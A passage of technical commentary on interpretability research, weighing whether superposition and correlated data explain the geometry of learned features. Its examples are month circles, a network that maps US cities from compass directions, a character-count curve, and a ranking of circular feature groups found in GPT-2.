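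In the word model of Prieto and colleagues, clusters and a circle of months arise from superposition and correlated data alone, which answers part of the argument. Mendel had already allowed for correlations but doubted whether a large correlation matrix counts as something a person understands. That doubt is reasonable, because the matrix for the 100 million features in Mendel's example would have about 5 × 10¹⁵ separate entries, thousands of times as many as the matrix of feature directions in a model with 10,000 dimensions. Correlations explain the geometry well only when they follow a simple rule, as they do for the months.

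Correlations cannot explain the structure a network learns from uncorrelated data. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the compass direction of one American city from another, using the 1,000 largest cities. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two were correlated. The network still arranged the cities as a map, and a linear readout predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98.

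They explain this by treating the network as having two features whose values are the coordinates, rather than 1,000 features that each mark the presence of a city. The map then follows from those two values without superposition. Keeping only the subspace for these values reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing that subspace and keeping the rest reduced it to 22%.

This answer works well for the map, where two numbers describe every position. It is less complete for the character count, where a single number traces a curve through six dimensions. We can't work out how the curve should bend from the count alone. We also need to know which counts the model has to distinguish and how later layers compare them with the line width, and neither the list of features nor their correlations contains this information. The curve therefore supports Mendel's position better than the calendar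 circles do.

The frequency of such cases is unknown. Mendel suspects that circles are only the easiest structure to notice, because they fit in a flat plot and researchers already knew them from modular arithmetic. Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2 and ranked 1,000 groups of directions by how hard they were to split into simpler parts. The circles for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th, so other groups scored just as well, but the team could interpret few of them. They could not tell whether such features are rare, have too many dimensions to recognise in a plot, or are missed by this grouping method.
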